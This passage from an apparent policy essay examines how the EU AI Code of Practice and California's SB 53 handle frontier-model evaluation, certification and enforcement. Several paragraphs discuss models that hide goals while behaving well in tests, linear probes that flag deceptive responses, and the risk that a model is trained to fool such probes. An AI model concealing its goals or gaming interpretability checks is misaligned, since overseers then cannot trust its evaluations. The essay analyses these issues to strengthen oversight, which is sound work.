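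Their argument applies better to the EU Code, which they coded amber. The Code requires a provider to justify its conclusion that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable. If the justification rests on the model having no hidden goals, good test behaviour is weak support for it, and an outside evaluator who sees only that behaviour cannot confirm it. But their coding treats the Code as accepting behavioural evidence alone, which understates its requirements. On paper, the Code gives evaluators grey-box access, since they are to receive, where appropriate, the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards.

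Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to use such access to look for evidence inside the model. They cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but most flags can still be wrong when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag about 10,100 responses in a million, and only 95 of those would be deceptive. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate further.

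Their proposed pilot therefore combines probes with two other methods. Researchers would alter parts of the model's internal activity to see which parts cause a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the provider's evidence did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. They also concede that a developer could train a model to produce favourable probe results, which would move the problem from the model's answers to its internals.

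### Compliance is not certification

The strongest reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that most of these laws require a developer to follow a process and disclose the results, without declaring any model safe. They do so partly because nobody knows how to verify the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu grant that, on this reading, "the audit gap is partly by design". The California Legislature said it aimed to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

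Compliance shows that a developer did what the law required, not that someone with the authority to judge examined the model and certified that it met a safety standard. California has no such certification step. In the EU, the provider itself determines whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the Model Report before release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version first. The Code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so adherence can hardly be conclusive evidence of safety.

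False assurance arises when a customer or politician hears that a model "complies with the AI Act" and takes this to mean that the EU has found it safe. Accountants have long called a similar problem the audit expectation gap, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of company accounts expect of auditors. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish their own idea from this older one, but the older one fits SB 53 better, because the statute guarantees little and the danger is that people will expect more of it.

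Disclosure can still make weak reasoning easier to find, depending on what a company must disclose. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 did not explain why the model was below the High threshold. Such a report would probably satisfy SB 53, which requires summaries of the assessments and their results. It would not satisfy the EU Code, which would have required OpenAI to justify its conclusion to the AI Office. The public might still not have seen that justification, because a provider has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

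### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, who had warned that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's ability, proposed a stricter rule in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argued that regulation should make developers identify and defend the main assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, a developer would have to defend the assumptions that it has considered all the important threats, that its test tasks are good proxies for real harm, and that it has brought out the model's full capabilities. A developer that uses the tests to predict that future models will be safe too would also have to defend the assumptions behind that prediction.

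Barnett and Thiergart propose that development stop if the tests show unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot adequately justify the assumptions behind them. The second condition makes the proposal demanding, because a model could fail every dangerous-capability test and its developer would still have to stop if it could not show that the failures reflected a real lack of capability. This removes the advantage of a weak test, since poor elicitation would count against the developer.

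However, Barnett and Thiergart thought many of these assumptions could not be well justified at the time. Applied strictly, the rule would have halted much of the work on advanced models in 2024. People who consider that work too dangerous to continue may welcome that. A legislature that disagrees would be tempted to accept weak justifications, and the declarations could then become another document that companies write to satisfy a regulator.

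The EU Code already contains a milder version, which requires providers to describe how they elicited the model, explain their assumptions about how people will use it, and say when their justification would no longer hold. A useful next step would be to make them publish the assumptions behind a claim of inability, so that outside experts could dispute them. For a model such as Astra, the provider would publish its assumptions about the model's safeguards and conduct.

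### What regulators can enforce

The EU's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Those powers let it request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Access matters most for the problems described here, because the regulator could repeat a test with better tools instead of relying on the provider's score. The Code also requires providers to submit at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. Five samples could show that a model had no tools or kept refusing, but would be unlikely to show a rare failure.

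A duty to publish a framework is easier to enforce than a duty to judge risk correctly. California's Attorney General could show fairly easily that a developer had published no framework or had ignored the one it published. Showing that a threshold was too high would be much harder, because the law lets the developer set it. The Commission has more grounds for a challenge, since it can dispute a provider's elicitation, its safety margin or its reasons for calling a risk acceptable. But without a numerical limit on risk, it would have to win that argument on technical grounds against a company that knows the model far better.

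That requires expert staff. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical experts much more than usual. They had assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 providers. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises it or sets priorities, its experts could spend much of their time on reports about models far from the most dangerous.
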